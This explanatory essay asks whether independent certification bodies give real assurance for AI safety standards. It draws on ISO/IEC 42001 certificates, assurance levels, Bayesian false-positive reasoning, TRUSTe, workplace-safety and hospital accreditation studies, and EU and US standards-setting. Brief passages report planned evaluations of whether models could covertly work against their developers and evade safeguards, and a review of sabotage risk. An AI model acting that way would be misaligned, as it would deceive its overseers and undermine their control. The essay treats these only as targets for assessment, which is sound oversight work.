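# Whether independent certification bodies give real assurance for AI safety standards

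## Standards, certificates and the bodies behind them

In certification, an organisation separate from the maker and the buyer vouches for something to people who cannot check it themselves. It compares a product, process or company with a written set of requirements (the standard) and issues a certificate if the requirements are met. Consumer goods, company accounts and food have long had similar outside checks. Such checks began later for AI, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than any of those three.

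Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, received an early certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. Anthropic (2025) announced the certificate on 13 January 2025. The certification firm Schellman Compliance issued it, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board, which approves certifiers, had accredited Schellman. Anthropic described the certificate as "independent validation" that it had a framework for handling the risks of its systems, and hoped it would give partners and the public further assurance of its commitment to AI safety.

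The certificate shows that Schellman, which another body had already accredited, examined how Anthropic manages AI and judged that it met the standard. It does not show that Claude is safe. Anthropic lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the elements of its framework, but a management-system certificate supports only the claim that Anthropic has and follows procedures for such testing. It does not cover the test results.

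The announcement also doesn't show whether a developer with poor procedures would have got the same certificate. The certificate gives real assurance if such a developer would very probably have failed, but it is only symbolic if good and bad developers obtain it about equally often. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing who did what before the certificate was issued.

### From the standard to the person who relies on it

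ISO and IEC, the two international organisations behind 42001, write their standards in technical committees in which national standards bodies take part. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the terms used below. Conformity assessment, the umbrella term, is any demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, and a specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated, in detail or in general terms. That latitude matters because two inspectors will usually agree on whether a door has a lock of the required strength, but whether an AI system has had "appropriate" testing depends mostly on the inspector's own judgement.

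Somebody must then turn the standard into a scheme, a set of rules for what the certifier examines, against which requirements, and how. The scheme's owner may be a government authority, a trade association or the certifier itself.

A certifier needs accreditation from an accreditation body, which formally states that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Accreditation is not a second assessment of the certifier's clients. The accreditation body's authority may come from a government, but ISO/IEC also allow it to come from contracts or simply from market acceptance. Under European product law, a member state designates the assessor, which is then called a notified body.

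The certifier selects which parts of the company to examine, since it can rarely look at everything, and gathers evidence by audit, inspection or testing. It reviews whether that evidence is suitable and adequate, decides whether to certify the company, and only then issues a certificate. Announcements of certification tend to omit ISO/IEC's caution that the assurance a certificate gives is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

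Each certificate also applies only within a stated scope. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced a 42001 certificate in November 2024, two months before Anthropic did. It covers four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. It gives customers no direct assurance about the company's other AI services. Keeping a certificate also requires repeat checks, which certifiers call surveillance. AWS reported in November 2025 that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings. If a later check goes badly, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Holders can also request withdrawal, so the loss of a certificate does not always indicate failure.

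The relying party, at the end of the chain, acts on the approval without seeing the evidence. AWS's announcement, as preserved in HKU SPACE's *AWS achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System accredited certification*, quotes one such party. Tim Tutt, a vice-president at the data company Snowflake, said that the certificate gave his firm confidence in AWS's commitment to responsible development and helped Snowflake's own customers to trust Snowflake's products. A remark in a seller's announcement is weak evidence of how buyers decide, but it shows that reliance can extend to a buyer's own customers, who are one step further from anything that Schellman, again the certifier, saw.

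### Who is doing the examining

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the examiner's relation to the thing examined. In a first-party assessment, the examiner is the provider or someone acting for the provider. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a user's interest in the result, as when a purchaser inspects a supplier. In a third-party assessment, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A company's attestation of its own conformity is called a declaration, while attestation by a third party is called certification.

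Under these definitions, an outside consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, so an outsider's name on a report doesn't prove that the assessment was third-party. ISO/IEC give regulators who enforce product law for the public as an example of the second party, because they represent users. Usage in AI policy is looser. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, uses "third-party assessment" in its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) for a range of arrangements in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems.

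ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An assessor can be independent without being impartial, for example if it takes no orders from the developer but wants to be hired again. Neither definition includes a rule about who pays the assessor.

### Certifying, auditing and evaluating

People use these three words almost interchangeably in talk about AI, and the differences are large enough to change what a reader should believe.

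Certification is a statement made at the end of a process, such as an audit. In an audit, the auditor gathers information and judges objectively how far the object meets requirements set beforehand. An audit need not lead to a certificate, and a certificate can be based on laboratory tests instead. Accountants use "audit" more narrowly, to mean the examination of financial statements and other past financial information.

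Evaluation is broader. Brundage and colleagues define it as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, while verification means confirming whether a particular claim is true. An evaluation needs no pass mark. If an evaluator finds that a model gives useful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure in 12 of 100 attempts, the result may be alarming, but it can justify granting or refusing a certificate only if somebody has already set a limit on how many successes are acceptable.

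OpenAI has commissioned work of this kind from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether selected models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. An expert could learn more from the answers than from most certificates. But ITPro's account does not mention any approval for Apollo to give, or a level of covert behaviour at which it would have to refuse.

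Evaluation can be as valuable as certification. Brundage and colleagues draw a lesson from penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a client's computer systems. These testers look for failures that nobody wrote down in advance and chain small weaknesses together, which an examiner with a fixed list of requirements is likely to miss. Certification, in turn, gives a verdict that means the same thing for every holder and that an insurer or a hospital can use without reading a technical report, but it depends on someone having first chosen the right requirements.

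ISO/IEC reserve "verification" for claims about past events or results already obtained, and "validation" for claims about an intended future use, which an assessor can at most confirm are plausible. An assessor can verify a developer's claim that it ran a certain test before release, but even a very good one cannot verify the claim that the model will behave well once millions of people have it.

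### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two auditors can reach favourable conclusions on the same company and mean quite different things. Accountants formally mark this difference in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for engagements other than audits or reviews of past financial information. Each engagement involves a practitioner who examines, a responsible party whose affairs are examined, and intended users whose confidence the conclusion should raise. The central idea is engagement risk, which is the risk that the practitioner expresses an inappropriate conclusion, such as a clean report, when the information is materially wrong.

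In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion that the company's statement meets the criteria in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and states the conclusion negatively: nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe the statement is materially wrong. Someone who barely looked could truthfully say this, so the assurance it gives depends on how thoroughly the practitioner looked. The IAASB therefore sets a minimum, though a low one, requiring that the work be likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential".

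The definitions of reasonable and limited assurance put no percentage on either level. IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025), which covers the newer field of company sustainability reports, calls reasonable assurance high but not absolute, and limited assurance substantially lower. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, likewise says the risk never falls to zero. Most jurisdictions that are making sustainability assurance compulsory have started with limited assurance and plan to require reasonable assurance later, which may be a realistic precedent for AI. However, readers used to audited accounts may mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

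For AI, the preconditions for assurance matter more than the levels. An accountant may take on an assurance engagement only if suitable criteria exist and the accountant expects to be able to get the evidence. Suitable criteria produce relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable information. If the accountant can't get the evidence and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the accountant must disclaim a conclusion or resign. Consulting is not assurance, and neither are "agreed-upon procedures", in which a client and an accountant agree on certain checks and the accountant reports the findings. Much of the outside testing of AI models looks more like agreed-upon procedures than like either level of assurance.

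Brundage and colleagues propose their own scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, the assessor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the assessor could rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. They consider a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to be among the first audits to qualify for any level. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Accountants would recognise this as an attestation engagement, in which an outsider checks a statement made by the company, rather than a direct engagement, in which the outsider does the measuring.

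### What exists for AI safety in late 2026

The certification chain for AI management systems is complete, from the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 to the customer who reads the certificate. Several links are missing for the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

Britain and the United States have government institutes that test models before release, and a small group of private organisations does similar work. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Those who got more usually worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an evaluation over which the client had enough influence would count as first-party, even if it was described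 as third-party. Several of Brundage's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that stand to gain if auditing grows, so the paper's case for more audits should be read with some caution. Its description of present weaknesses is more credible, because it reflects poorly on arrangements in which those same organisations take part.

A year later, the contracts are more ambitious, but the standards are still missing. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements for staff from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company as embedded evaluators. When critics called the access too narrow, OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. The reply is reasonable, but the lack of standards also means that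 nobody can find OpenAI or its assessors in breach of one. Goodfire's work is especially unlike certification because, according to ITPro, it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Such a body might both write a standard and apply it. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers.

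Legislators have also acted. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says three US states laid the groundwork for outside audits of frontier models, and expects the auditors to work much as accounting firms do. California's SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are AI auditors that the state designates. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes IVOs in general as assessors who can certify models against specific claims or requirements. That would be certification in the full sense, provided the requirements are good. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would place outside evaluators inside the leading developers. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, written in the last week of November 2026, still lists who would license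 the auditors and who would pay them as open questions.

Founding a body would not by itself supply the missing standard. Evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain "notoriously difficult" to construct, as CDT puts it, and there is little agreement on which risks matter most or how they would arise. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A new committee could write requirements for record-keeping and staff responsibilities without much trouble, but requiring that a model not deceive its operators would be far harder, because the committee would also have to specify a test that a deceptive model fails.

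The value of any resulting approval will depend on how the arrangement is designed. Membership determines who writes the standard and governs the body that applies it. Independence depends on who chooses and pays the assessor, and confidentiality on what the assessor may see and publish. The assessor's mandate covers its scope (what it examines and how long the finding holds) and its powers (what follows from a pass, a failure or a refusal to cooperate). Oversight concerns who checks the certifier. Anthropic's January 2025 announcement provides a little information about oversight by naming the certifier, Schellman, and the accreditor. It contains nothing about the fee, the records Schellman saw or any faults it found.

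## When an approval tells an outsider something

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a certificate should change an outsider's confidence in a developer:

*posterior odds of conformity = prior odds × P(pass | conforming) ÷ P(pass | failing)*

The prior odds are the odds the outsider gave before hearing of the certificate, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(pass | conforming) is the chance that a developer that meets the standard gets the certificate, and P(pass | failing) is the chance for a developer that doesn't. A certificate given to a failing developer is a false positive. RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government post, treats keeping false positives rare as a main purpose of governing a certification scheme.

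Suppose an outsider is 80% confident that a developer meets the standard, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the certifier passes 95% of conforming developers. If it passes 10% of failing ones, the ratio of the two pass rates is 9.5, so an approval raises the odds to 38 to 1 and confidence to about 97%. If it passes 80% of failing ones, the ratio is about 1.2 and an approval raises confidence only to about 83%. If both kinds of developer pass equally often, confidence stays at 80%, however thorough the process looked. The table adds two outsiders who start with less confidence.

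| Failing developers that pass | Ratio | Starting at 80% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 97% | 90% | 70% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 83% | 54% | 23% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 80% | 50% | 20% |

A strict certifier is most useful to the sceptic in the last column, and a lax one is of little use to anyone. Rejecting conforming developers is also a poor substitute for rejecting failing ones. If an outsider is 50% confident that a developer conforms, approval from a certifier that passes only 60% of conforming developers and 10% of failing ones would still raise that confidence to 86%. Approval from a certifier that passes 95% and 30% would raise it only to 76%.

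On the same numbers, a refusal by the strict certifier should cut an outsider's confidence from 80% to about 18%, and a refusal by the certifier that passes 80% of failing developers should cut it from 80% to 50%. Outsiders can use this only if they hear about refusals, which certifiers often don't publish.

"Pass" in the formula also has to include the decision to apply. If failing developers are twice as likely as others to apply to the lax certifier, perhaps because they need a good reputation more, the ratio is about 0.6, and a certificate should lower an outsider's confidence from 80% to about 70%. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can happen even though the certifier is slightly better than chance at telling its applicants apart.

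The share of developers that fall short of a standard but are approved anyway, out of all those that fall short, is hard to measure because someone has to identify the failures without relying on the certifier. Researchers did this in the Indian state of Gujarat by re-testing factories that pollution auditors had already examined. For websites, an automated system did the checking.

### The TRUSTe web seal

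TRUSTe certified the privacy practices of websites for up to $7,999 a year, and the sites displayed its seal on their registration and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most visited. Edelman measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised as a board member. SiteAdvisor's software entered a fresh email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also used a virtual computer to install every program a site offered and scan for spyware.

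Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones held the seal, so the ratio in the formula was about 0.45. A visitor who knew only that a site was popular could have put the odds that it was trustworthy at 39 to 1. After noticing the seal, the visitor should have lowered those odds to about 17 to 1.

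Certified sites still did significantly worse when Edelman compared only sites with forms and downloads. He made this comparison because such sites may have both more ways to fail an automated test and more reason to buy a privacy seal. The result also held when he controlled for traffic and type of site.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous because 12% of applicants did not earn certification and every site that did had to change something first. But the rejection rate alone does not show that the seal was reliable, because many of the other 88% may also have deserved to fail. Other figures in Edelman's paper are harder to reconcile with a rigorous process. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led it to require a change from a member.

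TRUSTe had a better defence in its own rules, which did not limit how much email a site could send or what software it could offer, so many of the 50 sites may have met the standard. The seal could then have been fairly accurate about which sites met the standard and still have misled visitors, who, as Edelman argues, took it as a general sign of good business. A customer who reads an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a finding that a model is safe makes the same mistake.

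BBBOnLine, a rival seal, did somewhat better. It required applicants to belong to a local chapter of the Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. Of 287 BBBOnLine sites in the sample, 3 were untrustworthy, which gives a ratio of about 2.4. This is weak evidence, because the difference was not statistically significant and the estimate was in the opposite direction among sites with forms or downloads. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants, while TRUSTe continued to operate.

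### Why empty seals survive

Edelman suggests that a certifier that starts with reputable members can rely on their reputation for years, because some visitors are slow to learn that a seal is worthless and others never do. If all visitors had learned this about TRUSTe's seal, it should in principle have collapsed, since they would have ignored it and sites would have had no reason to pay for it. TRUSTe's membership fits this explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Because Edelman judged past members by their behaviour at the time of his study, these figures show that later recruits were worse, but not whether the early members had changed.

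*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) gives a different explanation, in which nobody is fooled and the certifier never lies. In its model, sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers don't, and a certifier can discover the quality and choose how much to reveal. The paper shows that in a class of such markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

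For example, suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and the certifier approves everything that isn't worthless. Buyers will pay $50, the average, for a certified product and nothing for an uncertified one, so every seller will pay almost $50 for a certificate. If the certifier published exact values instead, no seller with a product worth $20 would pay that fee, and the certifier would earn less. Its certificates are all true, but every product on sale has one, so a buyer learns nothing from seeing one and would learn something only if a certificate were missing.

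Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but competition also lets clients shop for a lenient assessor, and RTAU's post warns of a "race to the bottom". *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that when sellers choose how good to make their products, even a monopoly certifier gives them a reason to make better ones, though quality remains lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

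An outsider can't infer bad faith from a certificate that shows only a pass. The voluntary American Energy Star label shows only that an appliance has met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the expected consumption and cost. *Coarse Grades* points out that certifiers with pass/fail labels typically keep the exact test results confidential. A simple label may attract middling firms that would refuse to publish an exact score, so the public may learn more overall. The outsider does still need to know how strict the standard was.

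Sociologists explain uninformative approvals without relying on the certifier's profits. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt procedures others consider proper because this makes them look legitimate, whether or not the procedures help with the work. When a procedure conflicts with the work, the organisation keeps it on paper and lets staff carry on as before, a separation Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Michael Power extended the argument to auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997). An auditor who can't inspect the work inspects the system meant to control it, and the organisation learns to produce the records this requires. The audit can then satisfy everyone involved even though nobody has examined what the public cares about.

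On this account, a buyer may require a certificate without trusting it. A hospital's purchasing department might ask an AI supplier for one because the hospital's own auditors will want to see it on file. Such demand can continue long after everybody has stopped learning anything from the certificate, so its popularity is poor evidence that it works.

### Certificates for workplace safety

If certificates for safety procedures were always decoupled from practice, firms that held them would be no safer than similar firms that didn't. Researchers can test this with OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that the British Standards Institution published in 1999. It is a useful precedent for ISO/IEC 42001 because both standards are used to certify management systems, and injuries are much easier to count than AI safety failures.

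*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) linked certification records to the injury figures that American workplaces must report when the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys them. The records covered just over 1,300 certifications from ten large certifiers, according to *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, a podcast episode about the research. The comparison could include only workplaces that also appeared in the injury survey, roughly 300 according to the British Standards Institution (BSI).

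Certified workplaces might be safer because safer workplaces are more likely to seek certificates, or because certification makes them safer. Viswanathan and colleagues found both. Workplaces that went on to be certified already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To estimate the effect of certification itself, the researchers matched each certified workplace with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in the two groups over time. They estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases serious enough to move a worker to another job or restrict their duties by 24%.

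This is good evidence against pure decoupling. But the method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without certification. If a new manager started a safety drive and applied for the certificate as part of it, the comparison would attribute the drive's whole effect to the certificate. BSI, which sells certification, claims that the research could "conclusively prove" that such a standard benefits an organisation as a whole, but a study of injuries at 300 workplaces cannot support that claim.

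An earlier study supports this. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that safety improved after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers, with larger gains where operations were more complex and more tightly linked.

A Spanish study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), was much less favourable. It used a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 62, but the difference was not significant in a simple comparison. The fatal accident rate was higher at certified firms. On its own, certification explained at most 0.1% of the variation in accident rates.

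Much of the disagreement seems to come from which firms are compared. In Spain, safety certificates were more common in dangerous industries. Across 51 industries, the share of certified firms correlated with the rate of minor accidents at 0.625. But certified building firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, against 186 at uncertified ones, though the certified firms were also larger. Firms in dangerous industries may therefore be more likely to seek certificates, while the safer firms within each industry may be more likely to get them. An outsider should start from what is typical of the same kind of firm, because comparing a certified builder with an uncertified bank would make almost any safety certificate look harmful.

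The Spanish data also have weaknesses. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues had no measurements from before certification, and their figures came from interviews with managers, which the survey team checked against other records when it could. The sample contains more certified firms than the ten large certifiers had certified in the whole United States over two decades. Spanish firms may have been keener to get certified, but some managers may have claimed a certificate their firm did not hold. The American study deserves more weight on whether certification reduces injuries.

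### Accredited hospitals

In American health care, "accreditation" means approval of a hospital itself, so it is equivalent to certification elsewhere in this field. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected instead. They followed 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over, and adjusted for the patients' other illnesses and each hospital's size, location and type.

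Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones. The difference missed the strict significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance to account for testing several outcomes. The death rate after six kinds of surgery was 2.4% at both groups of hospitals. Medical readmissions were slightly but significantly lower at accredited hospitals (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated those hospitals slightly worse.

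The comparison group limits what we can conclude from these numbers. A hospital that wants payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, must pass an inspection by either a private accreditor or the state. Lam and colleagues therefore compared private accreditation with state inspection, and found that it added very little benefit. They did not compare either with no inspection at all. If both kinds of inspection kept the worst hospitals out, the two groups would look alike even though both inspections worked.

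The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, objected that larger hospitals treat sicker patients and that many of the small state-inspected hospitals did not perform some of the operations studied (PSQH, *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?*). The objection has some merit, because billing records can show that a patient has heart failure without showing how severe it is. But richer hospitals are also more likely to choose accreditation, which should have made accreditation look better than it is. The objection is weaker against another finding, that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other private bodies. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared the Joint Commission with one rival on 24 measures and found a significant difference on one, about as many as chance would produce.

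Other research is more favourable to accreditation. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, contrasted Lam's study with 170 others, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and 4 were negative. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, looked at 24 studies of patient outcomes and counted 15 with positive effects, 5 with no effect and none that was negative overall. These counts weight weak and strong studies equally, and many of the weak ones share a design problem.

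A simple before-and-after comparison cannot show whether accreditation caused an improvement. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that fewer heart attack and stroke patients in South Korea died after their hospitals gained accreditation than before, but treatment may have been improving anyway. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) shows how much a comparison group can matter. The average general mortality rate fell from 12.0 to 10.5 at Mexican public hospitals that gained accreditation, but the evaluation also used data from hospitals that had not, and concluded that accreditation did not improve the quality of care.

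Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, came closest to observing decoupling directly. They studied admissions to 1,984 hospitals from three weeks before an unannounced Joint Commission visit to three weeks after it. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, mortality fell among patients admitted during the week of the visit and then returned to its usual level. The hospitals could evidently do better while inspectors were present, but the certificate that followed also covered the weeks when they were not.

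All these outcome studies test both whether the certifier can tell which organisations conform to the standard and whether conforming makes anyone safer. A disappointing result could come from a lax certifier or from a standard with the wrong requirements. Lam and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because hospital inspectors focus more on staffing, facilities and procedures than on how patients fare.

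### When selection matters and when it doesn't

A customer choosing between two suppliers has little need to know whether certification makes firms careful or careful firms seek certification. If careful firms seek certificates and careless ones don't, a certificate is informative even if the certifier has never improved a firm. It can be informative even if the certifier has never refused anyone, provided that preparing for certification is demanding enough to deter careless firms.

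A legislator who wants to make certification compulsory needs to know the difference. Once every developer has to apply, applying is no longer a sign of a good developer, and only the certifier's strictness can separate good developers from bad. The lower injury rates that American workplaces had before certification would not support a compulsory scheme. The 20% reduction might, if firms forced to apply put in as much work as firms that volunteered. That is doubtful, because decoupling is most likely where an organisation wants the certificate but has no interest in the procedures.

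For AI, nobody can yet fill in the formula with measured numbers. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of AI systems, found that more than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals and that fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Without a standard, nobody can sort developers into those that conform and those that fail, or measure the pass rate for either group. Better research will only partly solve this for frontier developers, because there are too few of them to ever allow a comparison like the one between 300 certified workplaces and their neighbours. An outsider will have to estimate the false-positive rate from how the assessor is chosen, what it can see and what it does when it finds a fault.

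## Membership: who writes the standard and governs the body

A certifier can apply a standard without error and still tell outsiders little if the standard leaves out what they care about, as TRUSTe's rules did. Members of a standards body decide what goes into the standard, so its content depends on who may join, who can afford to attend and how the body counts votes.

### The European committee for AI Act standards

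The EU's AI Act uses general language to set requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or judge creditworthiness. For example, a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, and its training data must be sufficiently representative. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn this language into technical requirements. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.

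Standards written by JTC 21 can acquire legal force. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system built to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity. A developer may comply in some other way, but must then show that its system meets the requirements. For some biometric systems, following the standard also lets the developer do its own assessment. In James Elliott, a 2016 case about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice held that standards of this kind are part of EU law even though private organisations write them. An unelected committee therefore has a large say in how many errors an AI system may make.

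The members of JTC 21 are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, which send delegations and nominate experts to the working groups that draft the text. Companies cannot join directly, but they can join the matching committee in their own country, and a multinational can do so in several countries at once. Employers generally pay for their experts' time and travel. Having an engineer spend a day a week on standards is a negligible expense for a large software firm but a noticeable one for a digital rights group with six employees. EU legislators have recognised this problem, and the Commission helps to fund organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms in standards work. These organisations can comment on drafts but cannot vote on whether a standard is adopted.

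The working groups decide by consensus, which in standards work means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. In practice, the chair usually judges whose opposition is important. A finished draft goes out for public comment and a vote of the national bodies, normally followed by a second, formal vote. Larger countries' votes count for more. Since a 2022 change in EU law, only national bodies can make the main decisions on standards the Commission requests. The change made the most difference at ETSI, the European telecoms standards organisation, where companies have their own votes.

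Consensus makes a strict clause easier to remove than to add. Suppose a draft says that developers *shall* measure a system's error rate separately for each ethnic group, and two large suppliers object that the data are hard to get. They can weaken the clause without winning a vote, by objecting until the group changes "shall" to "should". In a standard, that turns a requirement into a recommendation, which a certifier can't fail anybody for ignoring. A patients' organisation that wants the stricter wording back has to persuade everyone else. Consensus usefully protects a small country or company from being outvoted, but it favours participants who would be content with no rule at all.

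The Commission provides a check that private schemes lack. It can refuse to list a weak standard, and it can write its own "common specifications" if the standards organisations fail to deliver. Member states and the European Parliament can also object. But these powers come late in the process, and a refusal after several years of drafting would leave developers with a legal duty and no agreed way to meet it.

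In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that tracks lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. If each member had one vote, the company and consultancy members could have won any simple-majority vote by themselves.

Standards bodies usually answer such counts by pointing out that nobody in JTC 21 votes as an individual. Delegations represent countries, each national body is supposed to balance the interests at home, and anyone may comment on a draft. This is a fair reply about voting but a less convincing one about drafting, because the working groups have settled most of the wording by the time the national bodies vote. JTC 21 itself seems to think some participants are under-represented, since it has set up a group to bring them in.

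The count has weaknesses too. It puts an employee of a cloud company in the same category as a self-employed consultant who may advise hospitals, and it doesn't measure who attends meetings or drafts the text. Most importantly, it shows that companies had the opportunity to weaken the text, not that they did. Showing that they did would require comparing successive drafts with the objections made to each, and outsiders can't see most of the committee's working papers.

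The Commission originally wanted the drafts by April 2025, but the first one to reach public comment, on quality management for AI providers, did so only at the end of October. That month the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to make the most delayed standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Small groups would finish the texts, and a standard that did well in the first vote could be published without a second. A month later the Commission gave the missing standards as a reason for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. A handful of experts may well write clearer requirements than a committee of more than a hundred, but everyone outside the small group loses a chance to object.

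### A standards body planned by three developers

JTC 21's standards concern high-risk uses of AI, not the safety of frontier models as such. The existing industry body for frontier models is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which Amazon and Meta later joined. Only companies that develop frontier models can be members. The Forum shares research and publishes guidance on safety practices, but it doesn't certify anyone.

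Hassabis made a more ambitious proposal in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggested that the United States set up a federally overseen standards body with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, and this would be voluntary at first. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that he and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic all favoured outside testing before release and a US-led body that could certify compliance and limit access to dangerous models.

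*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a federal version of the plan under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator on which Hassabis modelled his idea. A draft executive order followed but stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same reporting, attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations may be right. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further.

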